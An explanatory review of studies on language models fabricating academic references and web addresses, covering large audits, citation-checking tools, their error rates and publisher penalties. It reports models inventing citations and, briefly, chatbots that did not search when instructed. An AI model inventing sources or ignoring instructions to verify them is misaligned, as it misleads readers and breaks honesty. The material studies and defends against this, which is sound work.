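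In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 valid responses, 76.7% of reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors said they paste in ready-made reference entries without checking them. Nearly three-quarters of all respondents thought peer review was ineffective at catching citation errors.

The list can't show a shift towards subtler fakes either, because it covers only one year. The 66% also isn't a good guide to the mix of fakes that models produce, because GPTZero's tool looks for citations that can't be found online and so should find wholly invented works more easily than near misses.

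Computational linguistics has the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* compared the titles cited in 17,842 papers from the field's three main conferences with databases, then checked unmatched titles by hand. It found at least one fabricated citation in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, a rise from 0.28% to 2.59%. These are lower bounds because the study screened only references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own venues. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* found its 30 confirmed fabrications in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026.

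In computational linguistics, only 123 of the 2,256 papers with exactly one unmatched title contained a fabricated citation, compared with 59 of the 77 papers with four or more. Because most affected papers have only one or two fabricated citations, finding them means checking many false alarms.

Xu and colleagues used a program to screen 2.2 million citations from AI and computer security conferences. It flagged 2,530 of them, less than 0.2%. Checking these took 16 people about a month, and they confirmed 739 as invalid, about 46 per person. The share of papers with an invalid citation rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025.

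### Two audits of PubMed Central

Two much larger audits came out in May 2026. Both cover PubMed Central, the US archive of full-text biomedical papers, but their totals differ widely.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published their review in *The Lancet*. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. For each reference with an identifier, a program retrieved the identifier's record and compared it with the reference as printed. Further filters, partly based on AI, removed mismatches caused by formatting, such as abbreviated titles. The program then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated if none of them had the work, and as real with a wrong identifier if one did.

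Of 97.1 million references checked this way, 4,046 were fabricated, spread over 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 it was one paper in 458, and among papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

In the worst example, a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented. All 18 fitted its narrow topic, named real urologists and were dated 2023 or 2024. Topaz and his colleagues say the fakes they found were generally on topic and correctly formatted, but they didn't test whether readers could spot them.

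Topaz told ThePrint that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. He checked this in February 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Most of the papers had probably been out for little more than a year by then, so the figure partly reflects how slowly journals make corrections. It also doesn't show whether readers noticed fakes without reporting them.

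Zhao and colleagues searched for each reference by title instead of identifier in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which together had 95.1% of the titles. A language model then removed items that weren't academic references and re-extracted garbled titles, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. A Google Scholar search reduced it further. Because some real references always fail such a search, Zhao and colleagues measured the unmatched share before chatbots became common, when it was fairly stable, and counted only the rise above it as fabricated.

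| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million from PubMed Central, January 2023 to February 2026 | 2.5 million from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, January 2020 to August 2025 |
| Which references they checked | Those with a PubMed identifier | Those with a title |
| What counts as fabricated | The identifier belongs to another work, and no database has the title | No database has the title, less the share that was normal before chatbots |
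| Total | 4,046 over three years | 146,932 in 2025 |
| Fabricated references per 10,000 PubMed Central papers, second half of 2025 | 51 | About 1,400 |

The last row is the fairest comparison. For August 2025, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central papers were fabricated. Their sample has about 51 references per paper, so this is roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, 27 times as many as Topaz found at the end of that year. So the gap isn't mainly due to the three preprint servers, which account for only about a third of Zhao's monthly total.

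The way Topaz selected references probably explains most of it. As Practical Neurology notes, the audit left out references without PubMed identifiers. It checked 97.1 million of 126 million references. Real biomedical articles usually have a PubMed identifier, but an invented article has none of its own, so it enters the audit only if its reference carries another article's identifier. A model could supply that identifier, or, as a Retraction Watch reader suggests, matching software at the publisher or the archive could attach it by mistake.

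Most fabricated references should therefore be among the 29 million. If about 1.1% of those were fabricated in late 2025, the two audits' results would match. That rate doesn't seem implausible, since Zhao and colleagues put the rate at 1.91% of all references on SSRN, a server for social science and law.

Zhao's estimate could also be too high, because it includes anything that has made titles harder to match since 2022, such as more citations to new preprints or real works whose titles a model has garbled. But the matching was lenient, so a fake title that closely resembled a real one would have passed. Gaps in the databases also wouldn't easily explain why the rise was larger in fields and in papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing.

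Topaz's team put the precision of its flags at 91% but didn't estimate the detection rate, so nobody knows how many fabrications it missed. Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at the medical review organization Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods. I would treat 4,046 as close to a minimum and 146,932 as a rough estimate of the real scale.

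### How much moderators and journals remove

Zhao and colleagues also followed fabricated references through two stages of screening. In the first, arXiv moderators decide whether a manuscript is suitable to post. The rate of fabricated references was 4.5 times as high in rejected manuscripts as in accepted ones, but moderators accepted so many more manuscripts than they rejected that 78.8% of the fabricated references still got through. Moderators don't check reference lists, so they presumably kept out the rest by rejecting manuscripts for other faults.

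The second check was journal review. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions journals later published, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. Reviewers and editors may have caught less than the remaining 14.7%, since authors also drop and replace references for other reasons when they revise. But they may have caught a larger share of the fabrications if some of the unmatched references were real works that the databases lacked, which nobody had a reason to remove.

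A journal's prestige gives only limited protection against fabricated references. The rate of fabricated references was clearly lower in the most influential tenth of journals and clearly higher in the least influential tenth, but among the journals in between it ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent pattern.

### What a rising count says about difficulty

It is tempting to read a twelvefold rise in published fabrications as a sign that they have become harder to spot. But as with any count of missed fakes, the number of citations and the share fabricated matter too, and here both authors and reviewers have a chance to catch each fake:

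published fakes = citations taken from models × share fabricated × share authors miss × share reviewers and editors miss

If models fabricated citations half as often but authors took 25 times as many citations from them, the number of fabricated citations in published papers would rise about twelvefold, even if each one were as easy to spot as before.

Reviewers and editors can't be responsible for much of the rise. They can't miss more than 100% of fakes, so for the share they miss to have grown twelvefold, they would have had to catch more than 90% of fakes in 2023. I see no reason to think they did. Topaz and his colleagues cite earlier reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, which suggests that reference checking was never standard.

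Nobody has measured how many of a chatbot's fabricated references authors remove before submitting a paper. If authors used to catch nine in ten and now catch half, five times as many fakes would reach the journals. That could happen because the fakes have become more convincing, or because authors have come to trust the tools and stopped checking.

A change in who uses the tools could have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues found that senior authors on arXiv papers with fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than those on similar papers. Someone new to a field is less likely to realize that a title is unfamiliar because the paper doesn't exist. If more newcomers take references from chatbots, authors will miss a larger share of the fakes even if the fakes stay the same.

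Both audits found that fabricated references began rising most steeply in mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. To explain the delay, Topaz and his colleagues point to the 100 to 200 days between a paper's submission and publication. That can't be the whole explanation, because preprints appear on arXiv within days and the rise there was just as late. Zhao and colleagues suspect the arrival of AI search and research assistants that insert citations automatically. Such tools would increase the number of fabricated references, but neither audit can identify the tool or model behind any particular one.

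The totals also depend on which fakes the lookup can find. *HalluCitation Matters* accepts a title if it is at least 90% similar to a real one, measured by character. "Attention Is All You Want" differs from the real title in four of its 25 characters, so it scores 84% and the program flags it. The same four-letter change in a title of 40 characters or more would pass. A title lookup would probably also accept the 12 citations in GPTZero's list that use a real work's title, even if the rest of the reference is wrong.

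The rise these audits report is in fakes that a title search can expose, so a shift towards near misses would look like an improvement, as in Naser's audit. Zhao and colleagues themselves call invented titles the most detectable form of the problem. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the *Lancet* audit had picked "low-hanging fruit" and that inaccurate or biased citations to real work were the bigger problem.

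Published fakes could still show whether models have become better at fabricating references, if someone compared fakes of the same kind from successive years. Zhao and colleagues have measured some features on arXiv that would suit this comparison. Authors named in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely to match any real researcher's profile than those in real references. Fabricated references also listed fewer authors, and the usual pattern of a junior first author and a senior last author was weaker. Naser, using a classifier, likewise found fewer authors on unconfirmed citations. If these differences narrowed from year to year, that would be good evidence that fakes were becoming more realistic. Zhao and colleagues give only overall figures, so the yearly comparison has yet to be made.

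Their data do show one way that checking is getting harder even without better models. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and a growing number of its entries are for works that don't exist, so a search for one of those titles returns a result. Zhao's own program treats a reference as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, so it misses a fake that enough authors have copied. A checker can avoid this mistake only by finding the work itself, on the publisher's site or in the journal's archive, which takes longer than finding an entry for it.

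## Screening submissions to ICLR 2026 by database lookup

Reviewers seldom look up references, but a program can look up every one. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, used such a program on submissions to its 2026 meeting. ICLR (2025) had told authors that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed use of language models, and that careless use often produces hallucinated references. GPTZero then scanned 300 of about 20,000 submissions and published one confirmed fabrication from each of 50 papers. Some of those papers had average review scores of 8 out of 10, so they would almost certainly have been accepted.

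In the full screening described by ICLR (2026), a program extracted the references from each submission and checked them against several bibliographic databases and a standard web search. Area chairs, who each oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, checked the flags, and the program chairs then checked all of them again. At least three people examined each flagged paper. If they confirmed a hallucinated reference, the chairs rejected the paper outright (a "desk rejection"), though authors could appeal. The chairs counted a reference as hallucinated if the work did not exist or if its details were "egregiously incorrect".

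The chairs say that the program had a significant false-positive rate, but give no figure. It would flag a real paper in another language, for example, if the authors had translated its title into English. Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero, which was working with the conference on a screening tool, checked more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 of them, in around 1,000 manuscripts.

The chairs wouldn't tell *Nature* how many papers they had rejected for this reason. But in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) collected 647 such rejections from the conference's public list, with 807 fabricated citations in total. Those rejections make up about 3% of the 19,525 valid submissions and roughly two-thirds of the flagged manuscripts. GPTZero's first scan, of 300 papers, had found fabrications in one in six. The rejection rate may be lower because those 300 papers weren't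 typical, because the chairs demanded stronger evidence, or because some authors withdrew their papers first. In all, 5,042 submissions were withdrawn.

If GPTZero flagged 9,000 of 700,000 citations, it wrongly flagged at most about 1.3% of the real ones. Most of the flags were still probably false alarms, because bad citations are rare. The 807 fabrications that Li and colleagues collected amount to 9% of the flags, although the chairs may not have listed every bad citation in a paper they were already rejecting.

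### How a lookup checker works

ICLR hasn't published its screening software, but Li and colleagues describe a similar checker, CiteTracer. Suppose it receives a PDF that cites the made-up chimera from the table of bad citations, "Translation Without Alignment" by Vaswani and his seven co-authors, NeurIPS 2018.

CiteTracer first uses a model to find and transcribe each entry in the reference list. A second model compares the transcription with an image of the entry, corrects mistakes and splits the text into fields, including title, authors, venue, year and DOI. It also rejoins entries that run over a column or page break. For the chimera, this produces a title, eight names, a conference and a year, but no DOI.

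The program then searches for the work, beginning with the cheapest source:

1. A local cache, which holds a copy of the computer science bibliography DBLP and every citation CiteTracer has already confirmed.
2. Any DOI or link printed in the reference.
3. Eight scholarly databases, searched at the same time.
4. The open web.

CiteTracer stops as soon as it can confirm the reference. The cache has no paper called "Translation Without Alignment", and the reference has no link to open. The databases might return "Attention Is All You Need", which has the same authors, along with other papers on translation. None of these is the cited work, so CiteTracer searches the web, where it finds no match either.

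At each stage, CiteTracer compares the reference with the records found so far, field by field. Simple rules first remove differences in capital letters, punctuation and well-known abbreviations. If a record then matches in every field, CiteTracer accepts the reference without using a language model. In this case, the authors and the conference match "Attention Is All You Need", but the title and the year don't, so a language model checks for a harmless explanation, such as initials in place of first names, and finds none.

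Finally, CiteTracer sends the case to one of three judges, which are language models with different instructions. One handles harmless variations, one handles unclear cases, and one handles references that the evidence contradicts or fails to support. The third judge would label the chimera "hallucinated" and name the title and year as the wrong fields. Unclear cases, which include nicknames, blog posts, and page numbers that no database records, get the label "potential".

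How convincing the chimera looks doesn't affect this procedure, but a fake takes longer to process than a real reference, as it does in a manual search. In tests, CiteTracer processed about one citation every two seconds. At that speed, ICLR's 700,000 citations would take 16 days. Human checking is the bigger constraint, because 9,000 flags would take more than three months at the pace of the 16 people who checked flags for Xu and colleagues.

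### Catching fakes that had already been caught

Li and colleagues built a test set of 2,450 citations. Of these, 1,023 were correct, 1,156 had one wrong field and 271 were unclear. CiteTracer gave the right diagnosis for 97.1%. It flagged all but two of the wrong citations and labelled 34 of the correct ones (3.3%) as hallucinated.

Most of the planted errors were wrong details, such as the venue or year, in references to real works. Only the 200 citations with altered titles could be near misses or chimeras, and CiteTracer flagged all of them. The set contains no entirely invented references, though these should be easier for a program to catch.

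The unclear citations give CiteTracer an advantage over its competitors. For 180 of them, Li and colleagues added a detail, such as a volume number, that none of CiteTracer's sources recorded. The expected answer was "potential", which GPT-5.5 gave for only 3.9% of them. GPT-5.5 was much closer to CiteTracer on the plainly wrong citations, catching 96.7% of them. It labelled 5.9% of the correct citations as hallucinated.

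The second test used 957 fabricated citations from papers that conferences had rejected.

| Source | Fabrications | Labelled "hallucinated" | Labelled "potential" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 807 | 796 (98.6%) | 11 |
| A conference that Li and colleagues don't name | 150 | 133 (88.7%) | 17 |
| Total | 957 | 929 (97.1%) | 28 |

CiteTracer accepted none of the 957 as real, but the conferences had already caught all of them. If ICLR's program matched a fabricated reference to a similar real paper, the chairs never saw it, so it couldn't be in this test. The 97.1% therefore measures how well CiteTracer agrees with earlier screening. Its detection rate on all the fabrications in the submissions could be much lower. The test also included no correct references, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms CiteTracer would raise on real manuscripts.

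### CiteAudit's test of other checkers

The benchmark *CiteAudit* includes a checker that does the same job in a different order. It first searches a memory of previously verified citations, then the web, and finally scholarly sources such as Google Scholar. It has no category for unclear cases, so it labels every reference either real or fake.

The memory step could accept citations that only nearly match a stored one. The program converts each citation into an embedding and accepts it immediately if the embedding is similar enough to a stored one. "Attention Is All You Want" might well be similar enough to "Attention Is All You Need". CiteTracer also checks a cache first, but compares the fields before accepting anything.

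For references that reach the later steps, *CiteAudit* treats a single added, missing or changed content word in the title as a mismatch. It also ignores any page where the citation appears only in another paper's reference list, which protects against fakes that authors have copied from each other.

*CiteAudit* has two test sets. For one, its researchers planted 2,500 errors among 3,586 real references. For the other, they sampled references from actual manuscripts and checked them by hand, finding 467 bad ones and 2,889 good ones. This second set is less affected by earlier screening than the ICLR citations, because the researchers looked for the errors themselves. However, it includes real works with wrong details, some of which may be human mistakes.

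| Checker | Planted errors caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Natural errors caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CiteAudit*'s own | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |

GPTZero caught 72.4% of the errors in both sets. If ICLR's screening did no better, it missed about 38 bad citations for every 100 it caught. GPTZero caught a similar share (67.5%) of the errors that Li and colleagues planted, and it wrongly flagged 37% of the correct references.

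GPTZero flagged only 1.3% of all citations at ICLR, which is hard to reconcile with those false-positive rates. At a rate of 47%, it would have flagged more than 300,000. GPTZero may have set its tool to report only the most suspicious citations, or its staff may have removed weaker flags. Either step would also have caused it to miss more fakes.

*CiteAudit* treats GPTZero's identical detection rates for planted and natural errors as evidence that the two kinds are similar. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was also the same for both, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught far fewer natural errors than planted ones. Their false alarms also changed greatly, rising for one and falling for the other. The researchers watched some of the chatbots work and found that they didn't always search when told to, which may partly explain the erratic results.

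*CiteAudit*'s own checker has much the best balance on natural errors, though its developers ran the comparison. Its false alarms would still be a problem at a conference. If 1% of references were bad, only about one in six of its flags would be right, and on ICLR's 700,000 citations it would raise around 36,000 false alarms.

### Exact titles or an overall score

Some checkers add up the similarity of several fields instead of requiring each one to match, and these could be more vulnerable to better fakes. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested one on GPTZero's list of 100 fabrications from NeurIPS 2025. The checker, on the website AtomGPT, finds the closest paper in Semantic Scholar and scores the reference out of 100:

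score = 0.60 × title similarity + 0.25 × author similarity + 0.15 × venue similarity

A reference that scores 80 or more is "verified", one from 60 to 79 is "partial", and anything lower is "likely hallucinated". The checker labelled 66 of the 100 fabrications "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". Its detection rate is 94% if "partial" counts as a catch and 66% if it doesn't. As with the ICLR citations, another checker had already caught all of these fabrications.

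Author names usually revealed the fabrications. Among the 78 whose author names the program could read, author similarity averaged only 8 out of 100. Titles were much less useful because many fabrications had titles close to a real one.

A model that listed researchers who actually work together would remove that clue. If the authors and venue match a real paper perfectly, they contribute 40 points, and a title similarity of 67 is enough for the reference to pass as verified. "Attention Is All You Want" would pass easily with the right authors and conference, but *CiteAudit*'s title rule would reject it even if every other field were correct.

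Whether lookup keeps working as models improve depends partly on how the program compares titles. This is an inference from the scoring rules, because none of these tests compares fabrications from different models.

Missing information can also help a fabricated citation pass. When the AtomGPT checker can't read the authors or the venue, it uses the title score in their place. Two of the six fabrications it marked as verified had no readable authors, so their scores depended almost entirely on their titles.

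### False alarms that have nothing to do with the model

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (July 2026), Badalova and Mayr ran five free checkers on three documents with 104 references. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 with problems, from wrong DOIs to works they couldn't verify.

| Checker | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
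|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even the most cautious checker wrongly flagged 28% of the good references. The test is small, and 26 of the bad references came from a single document, so the ranking could easily change. But Badalova and Mayr trace the errors to problems that any checker must handle, whichever model wrote the citation.

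Some false alarms come from errors in reading the PDF. Li and colleagues gave Hallucinator the same citations in two forms. It wrongly flagged 3% of the correct ones when it received them as BibTeX, a format that labels each field, and 17% when it had to extract them from a PDF. It also apparently failed to read many of the others in the PDF at all. CiteTracer reads PDFs more carefully, but its false alarm rate still rose from 3.3% to 6.8%. In a separate comparison of ways to extract the fields, simple rules got the authors right for 85.6% of references and a language model for 98.2%.

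A checker may also fail to find a work because the databases don't include it or are overloaded. Semantic Scholar limits how many requests a program can make. If Semantic Scholar returns nothing, the AtomGPT checker scores the reference zero, as if the work didn't exist. Li and colleagues warn that CiteTracer can reach such limits when it sends many requests at once, as it would need to for a large conference.

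Preprints complicate database lookup because they often change before publication. A paper posted in 2023 might appear at a conference in 2025 under a different title, and a reference might then combine the old title with the new venue. *CiteAudit* accepts a difference of up to two years between a preprint and its published version, but not a changed title. Li and colleagues count a year that is off by one as a hallucination, so the two checkers could disagree about the same reference.

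Tay found several of these problems when he ran 100 references from two academic search tools through a checker. It flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real. Some had changed titles between versions and others had no DOI. In one case, the title "Cite Unseen" had lost its first word.

Requiring exact titles catches citations whose titles are almost right, but it also flags real works whose titles have changed. Better models won't reduce these false positives.

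### What editors and conferences do with the flags

Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. A real reference normally appears in the same form in other papers' bibliographies, so she uses plagiarism software to look for references that match only partly or oddly, then checks those by hand. Authors whose submissions contain a fabrication can't submit the work to the journal again.

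Practices vary more among large publishers. Frontiers runs an automatic check that flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though some are false alarms. IOP Publishing screens submissions to all its own journals with a tool from the company Grounded AI. Springer Nature says it withdraws submissions with hallucinated citations, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions.

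Grounded AI's chief executive says that its tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers. Journals reject many weak papers for other reasons, which also removes their fake references, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that publishers detect most problem citations. In the preprints that Zhao and colleagues followed, most fabricated references survived journal review.

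The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) says reviewers for its 2026 conference spotted many nonexistent references, which led to desk rejections. After the remaining papers had been accepted and no longer had to be anonymous, the organizers ran an automatic check and had experts confirm every flag. They found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers and rejected all of those papers, though some authors had probably booked their travel. Authors who want to resubmit have to go through the normal process.

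arXiv punishes the authors as well as rejecting the paper. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the rule on X in May 2026. Authors face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output, and hallucinated references are one of his examples. After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will post them. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that one offence is enough, but that a moderator has to flag it and a section chair has to confirm it. Authors can appeal. As of June, according to Tay, arXiv had not put the rule on a formal page of its own site.

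Times Higher Education covered arXiv's ban under the headline *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can report those that get through, according to CERN Courier (2026). But submissions have doubled in two years, and Gault (2026) reports that arXiv has begun limiting them because its moderators can't keep up. Subtle fakes are also harder than crude ones to prove to the required standard, since an author can explain one wrong word in a title as a typing error.

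These penalties give authors a good reason to run a free checker before they submit. If many do, they will remove the fake citations that such checkers can find, leaving conferences with the ones that pass. The fabrications in submissions would then look subtler from year to year, even if the models that wrote them had not changed.

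## Models that search before they cite

A model with a search tool can look for a paper before it writes the reference. The tool sends a query to a search engine and returns titles, web addresses and extracts. The model still writes the reference itself, either copying the details from a search result or rebuilding them from memory, and a reader can't tell which it did.

Invented works should become rarer, because the model can draw on real ones. The remaining errors are more likely to be wrong bibliographic fields, details from the wrong version of a paper, and links that don't open. Two studies from April 2026 measured such errors.

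### Wrong details for papers that exist

Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each of 931 papers and asked for a BibTeX entry. The papers came from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. 393 were among the most cited papers of 2010–2022, 347 had few or no citations, and 191 were from 2025 or 2026, mostly too recent for the models to have learned. The researchers scored nine fields per entry and accepted the details of any citable version of a paper.

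The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. That is close to the 49% that Bernstein and colleagues found for ChatGPT-5's orthopaedic references. Most errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the fields and made up only 1.8%.

| Field | Well-known papers | Little-cited papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
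| Title | 90.6% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Type of publication | 99.4% | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| Volume | 89.8% | 82.5% | 57.2% |
| Issue | 74.1% | 71.5% | 59.3% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
| All fields | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

The author row overstates the models' accuracy because the prompt gave them the first author. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every author's surname, accuracy on recent papers fell from 79.8% to 68.2%. The prompt also supplied the title, and most of the title errors were small differences in formatting.

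Rao and Callison-Burch think the models often find the right paper and then rebuild its details from memory, which works only for papers they memorized in training. This is an inference, because the search tools don't show which details a model copied. The search tools' coverage must matter too, because GPT-5 got 59.7% of the fields right for AI papers from 2025 but only 34.6% for those from 2026, although its training cutoff came before both.

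All three models got 92–93% of the fields right on well-known papers. On recent papers, Gemini 3 Flash still got 83.4% right, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap therefore seems to come from how well each system searches and uses the results. Consulting more sources isn't enough, since GPT-5 typically consulted 50 per paper and Gemini only 8.

Despite most of these errors, a reader should still be able to find the paper by searching for its title. Of the 1,372 faulty entries, 895 had one or two wrong fields, and 14 had three or more fields from a different work. Some errors are easy to overlook, such as *Physical Review A* in place of *Physical Review Letters*. The experiment can't show how often a model with search invents a work, because every request named a real one.

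Rao and Callison-Burch also tested a correction program, clibib, which retrieves a paper's record through a server built for the reference manager Zotero. They first let GPT-5 and Claude call the program while searching. The share of correct fields rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but 4.8% of the previously correct fields became wrong.

A separate correction step worked better. After each model finished its entry, software fetched the official record, and the model revised the entry against it without searching. For the three models combined, the share of correct fields rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, and the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct became wrong.

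Rao and Callison-Burch credit the separation of searching from revising. But in the separate search step, the software looked up each paper using the address, DOI or title in the benchmark's own data, so it started from the right paper. In the combined version, the model had to find the identifier itself. An author correcting a chatbot's reference would have only the details in that reference, and the models' DOIs were right 75.5% of the time. Most authors would therefore probably achieve less than 78.3%.

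### Web addresses that never existed

Chatbots often cite a web address instead of a full reference. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether these addresses work. Their program requested each address and counted it as broken if the connection failed or the site returned any error other than "access forbidden", which many publishers' sites return to any automated request.

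The program then looked up each broken address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. A saved copy from any date shows that the page once existed. If the archive had no copy, Rao and colleagues counted the address as hallucinated.

This test can err in both directions. The archive never saved some real pages, so the test would count them as hallucinated once they went offline. An invented address can pass as working if the site redirects unknown addresses to its home page. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but gaps in the archive would make the rates too high.

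The table covers answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English from an existing benchmark. The two deep research agents run many searches and write long reports, while the other systems search and answer directly.

| System | Addresses cited | Broken, never archived | Broken, once archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
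| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 402 | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 387 | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues report that agents do worse than plain search: 10.7% of the agents' web addresses had never been archived, compared with 4.8% for plain search. But this can't support a general rule, because Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses and OpenAI's agent showed the opposite pattern. Google's agent had a much higher rate than Google's search models, while OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than any of OpenAI's four search models.

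Both companies' agents cited more never-archived addresses per answer than their search models did. Google's agent cited 113 addresses per question, about 15 of them never archived, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search cited fewer than one never-archived address. OpenAI's agent cited about 1.4, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for OpenAI's search models. Someone checking an agent's report probably has more invented addresses to find, even when they make up a smaller share of the total.

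None of the broken addresses from OpenAI's four search models had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models wrote addresses without retrieving the pages. But the evidence is only about 110 broken addresses, and there could be other explanations. For example, if the links carried tracking tags, the archive might have saved the pages only under the plain addresses.

They also checked 168,021 web addresses from newer models answering experts' questions in 32 fields. About 8% were broken, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. However, the addresses came from the search tools' records rather than the models' answers, so the models could not have invented them, and the figures mostly measure dead links in search results.

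Their correction tool, urlhealth, lets a model run the same kind of check on its own links and replace the bad ones. On 435 of the experts' questions, the share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of this drop may be because the researchers counted different links, since the earlier figures seem to include every link the search tools returned and the later ones only those the models proposed to cite.

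The tool also couldn't classify 10–20% of the links, often because sites blocked it. Rao and colleagues opened a sample of such links in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If that rate holds for the corrected answers, another 1–2% of their links are broken.

GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, called the same tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still bad. More capable models are better at acting on the result of a lookup, which is one way they make checking easier.

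### References written by code

A system can also prevent invented references by never letting the model write one. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a design for academic search tools that works in four steps:

1. The database gives every passage a unique identifier, and the search returns passages with their identifiers attached.
2. The model writes its answer and cites only identifiers. Asked for Singapore's oldest public branch library, it might write "Queenstown" followed by the identifier of the passage that says so.
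3. Ordinary code checks that each identifier belongs to a passage the search returned, which exposes any that the model made up.
4. Code replaces each identifier with the full reference stored in the database.

With this design, checking an identifier against the list of retrieved passages shows whether the model invented it. The result doesn't depend on how plausible the reference looks, so a larger model can't make a false one harder to detect.

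The code can't check whether the model chose the right passage or whether the passage supports the sentence. It also copies any mistake in the database record, such as a preprint's year attached to the published article. The model could still name a work in its prose without citing an identifier, perhaps a work it found in a retrieved paper's reference list, unless the developer prevents this.

The design needs a collection of documents with reliable records. Tay notes that general chatbots can't easily adopt it for the open web, where a page may have no such record. A chatbot could still link only to pages it has opened, as Rao and colleagues recommend.

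Using software to copy references from a database can make them much more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch describe an experiment by Szeider in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify 104 computer science papers from deliberately vague descriptions and supply their references. With web search, 28.2% of the references were entirely correct. When software exported the chosen record directly from the DBLP bibliography, 82.7% were.

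OpenEvidence, a medical service that answers questions from retrieved literature, did even better in a small test. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots ten questions about surgery for hypospadias, a birth defect of the penis. Two reviewers then searched for every reference.

| Chatbot | References | Verifiable | Fabricated | General mention of a guideline |
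|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 3 | 0 | 34 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 5 | 5 | 21 |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 4 | 13 | 20 |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 17 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

(The remaining references were partly verifiable or missing.) Gemini also fabricated nothing, but mainly because it seldom cited a specific work.

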